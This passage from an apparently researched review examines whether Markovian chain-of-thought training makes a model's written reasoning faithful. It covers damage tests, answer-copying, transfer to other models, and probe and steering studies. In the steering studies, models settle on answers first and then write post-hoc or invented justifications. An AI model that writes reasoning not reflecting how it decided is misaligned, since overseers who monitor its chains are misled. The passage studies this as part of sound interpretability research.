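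Much of the Markovian model's greater sensitivity, which Viteri and colleagues take as evidence that its chains contribute more to the answer, comes from a difference in what the two models have as input. Suppose both models give the right option a probability of 0.8 with the chain intact. When the chain is deleted, the Markovian model has no information about the question, and its probability falls to 0.25, a loss of 1.16 nats. The other model still has the question as input, so its probability might fall only to 0.6, a loss of 0.29 nats. The gap of 0.87 nats would appear even if the two chains were word for word the same.

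Neither model can add fifteen numbers without writing down the working, so both depend completely on the chain for the sums. When a fifth of the chain's characters were replaced, each model lost about half of its correct answers. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the model with access to the question did slightly worse because the garbled working contradicted the numbers in the question. Ordinary training had already produced a chain the model needed, because the task required one. Hiding the question makes a difference on tasks where the model could otherwise answer without the chain.

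A fairer comparison would give both models the question during the test, or neither. If the Markovian model still followed a damaged chain when it also had the question, the training would have changed how it uses chains, not just what input it receives.

Damage tests can also make the final steps of reasoning look more important than they are. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrates this on GSM8K solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed only the answer line, accuracy was 96%, and corrupting the last third then lowered it only to 92%.

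Garcia then combined good and bad reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table gives the share of questions that two models answered correctly.

| Chain given to the model | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, correct answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong reasoning, correct answer line | 95% | 99% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong answer line | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong answer line | 2% | 5% |

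These models mostly copied the stated answer. Larger models copied it much less often, and in a similar test Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong answer line only 1% of the time. Viteri and colleagues' Llama has 8 billion parameters, which is in the size range where copying is common, and the chains they print for the sums and for GSM8K both state the answer. Their damage tests may therefore show in part that the model needs the answer written in the chain.

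The ARC results fit this suspicion. Cutting text from the beginning of the chain lowered the Markovian model's score by 43.9 points more than its counterpart's, while cutting from the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. These 50-token chains may give the answer near the start and justify it afterwards, or they may begin by restating the important part of the question. Reading a sample would show which explanation is right.

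### Chains that help other models

Viteri and colleagues tested whether Llama was writing its chains in a private code by giving its GSM8K chains to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As Llama improved during training, its chains also made the correct answer more probable for all three models, at roughly the same pace. Mistral's chains for Wikipedia likewise became more useful to Llama. GPT-2, from 2019, is far too weak to decode anything sophisticated, so Viteri and colleagues conclude that the chains contain reasoning in natural language.

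This is good evidence against a private code, because models that took no part in the training would be unable to decode an arbitrary relabelling. It is better evidence on that point than the answers Sullivan and Koller's readers guessed from partial chains, because it comes from following the same model's chains as they change.

It is weaker evidence of readable reasoning. One of Llama's trained chains calculates that the smallest frog weighs 12 pounds and the largest 120, and ends, "Therefore, the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest frog." Any model that can copy a number from the previous line will assign 108 a high probability. GPT-2's improvement is the best argument against a code, but it is also what one would expect if most of the improvement came from the stated answer, since GPT-2 is poor at following arithmetic. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a chain consisting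 only of "the answer is 5" would pass a transfer test perfectly, though it is hardly reasoning at all.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem earlier, for written explanations of a model's decisions, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They say an explanation leaks if an observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, which is what Markovian training rewards. They don't regard leaking as a fault, and estimate that people's own explanations leak 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. But they measure separately how much leaking and non-leaking explanations help an observer who already has the question, and give the two groups equal weight, so that a model can't get a high score mainly by revealing the answer.

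In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), Cheng, Chen and colleagues measure how much a chain of reasoning helps another model before the chain reaches the answer. They cut chains from three stronger models into ten segments each and gave weaker models the first segment, then the first two, and so on. The weaker model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

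When the weaker models had to answer AIME competition mathematics problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. The second figure overstates the chains' contribution, because the weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of the problems alone. But Cheng and colleagues also found 494 cases in which a model failed alone and succeeded when given part of a chain that had not yet stated the answer. About half of these partial chains supplied a useful approach, and nearly all the rest supplied concrete steps such as an equation or a partial calculation.

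Viteri and colleagues' test resembles the first condition, since the other models had to predict the answer immediately after the chain. The AIME result would then suggest that most of the transfer came from the stated answer. But GSM8K is much easier, and a model might do the last subtraction by itself. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer even when the models had to respond at once, largely because they already knew some of the material.

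A chain can influence another model's answer even after its stated answer is removed. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, used a language model to delete explicit answers from chains about medical calculations before passing them to other models. Two models gave the same answer about 25% of the time without a chain, and as much as 66% of the time when they shared one. They often agreed on a wrong answer, so the chains did more than help them recall something they already knew.

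Pal and colleagues also trained two small models with correctness rewards and no special protection for the chain. Agreement among the models that read their chains rose from 11% to 39% for the first model and from 25% to 46% for the second. On this measure, answer-only training made chains more useful to other readers. However, the first model's chains only made readers agree more often, without improving their accuracy.

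The evidence is mixed on whether people benefit too. In a small study by Pal and colleagues, 15 researchers rated four kinds of chain, and the kinds that produced more agreement among models also got better ratings for clarity. Roytburg and colleagues found that chains that helped weaker models were also somewhat easier for weak monitors to check in mathematics and logic, but less so when the reasoning rested on facts. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), however, participants rated the mental effort of reading DeepSeek-R1 chains at 4.59 out of 5, even though those chains were very useful for training another model. Learning from a chain is different from reading it, but this result is a reason not to assume that chains that help models also help people.

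Viteri and colleagues did not run a study with human readers. The question-answering chains they print are easy to follow, apart from some padding. After adding the fifteen numbers correctly and stating the total, Llama fills its remaining tokens with "Spoiler: to solve the problem, just add continuously, like a summarized version, to".

A stricter version of the method would delete the stated answer before scoring the chain. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They remove the answer from a chain and ask GPT-4o mini for its own answer, once with the question and once without it. If the two answers match, they count the chain as sufficient. They also measure causal importance, which is how much the probability of the model's answer changes when they cut the chain short.

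Yu and colleagues first applied these measures to ordinary correctness training of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks and causal importance on 19. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any chain worked about as well, so the chain added little. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. When the researchers added rewards for both measures, both improved and accuracy stayed the same. This is encouraging, though they call their sufficiency measure permissive because a chain can pass without containing every step.

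### Deciding first and arguing afterwards

The abstract of an earlier version, *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, claims that a model that can predict the coming text "must have used the CoT". The model does have to use the chain when it answers, but it may not have used the chain to decide what the answer would be.

Suppose a model reads an ARC question and recognises at once that the answer is C. It then writes a short argument for C, choosing whatever facts support it. The question is removed, and the model answers C from its argument alone. The chain is sufficient, because it leads to C. It is complete, because the model can no longer see the question and so can't draw on it. It is also necessary, because changing it to an argument for B would change the answer to B. Other models that read the argument would also answer C. The chain therefore has all three properties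 that Jia and colleagues use to measure faithfulness, even though the model didn't use the argument to choose C.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They claim only that the chain is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation, but they think the KL penalty and the length limit make after-the-fact arguments unlikely in practice. Neither measure seems well suited to preventing them. A brief, fluent argument for a known answer is the kind of text the model would write before this training, so the penalty does little to discourage it. Such an argument also fits into 50 tokens more easily than a real search would.

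There is direct evidence that models can settle on an answer before they begin the chain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict the yes-or-no answers that five small models would eventually give, using the models' internal activations just before the chain began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, and mostly above 0.9 on sports. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, which is also the task where writing a chain generally helped the models most.

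Next, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote its chain. This often flipped the answer, and the chains changed to match. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence about sports plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the chain stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

Because the steering continued throughout the chain, the result shows that this internal signal can control the argument, but not that the decision was final before the first word. The effect was also weak in the one reasoning model tested. Still, the result shows how a model can change its premises to fit an answer. Markovian training would do little to discourage an invented premise that leads to the right answer, because the chain would still be enough to produce that answer. It might discourage true premises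 followed by an answer they don't support, but only if the chain didn't also state that answer.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted a misleading chain on the anachronism questions, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Models can therefore follow a misleading chain even when they don't need a chain to answer, so a changed answer in a damage test does not prove that the original chain produced the decision.

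How much this matters probably depends on the task. An 8-billion-parameter model can't be expected to know the sum of fifteen numbers before it starts writing, so the running totals in its chain are very likely how it computes the answer. But it may well settle on an ARC answer before it writes the chain. Viteri and colleagues have released their code, and a probe like Cox and colleagues' on a Markovian model would test this directly. If the probe could predict the ARC answers before the chain began but not the sums, there would be reason to distrust the ARC chains as a record of how the model decided.
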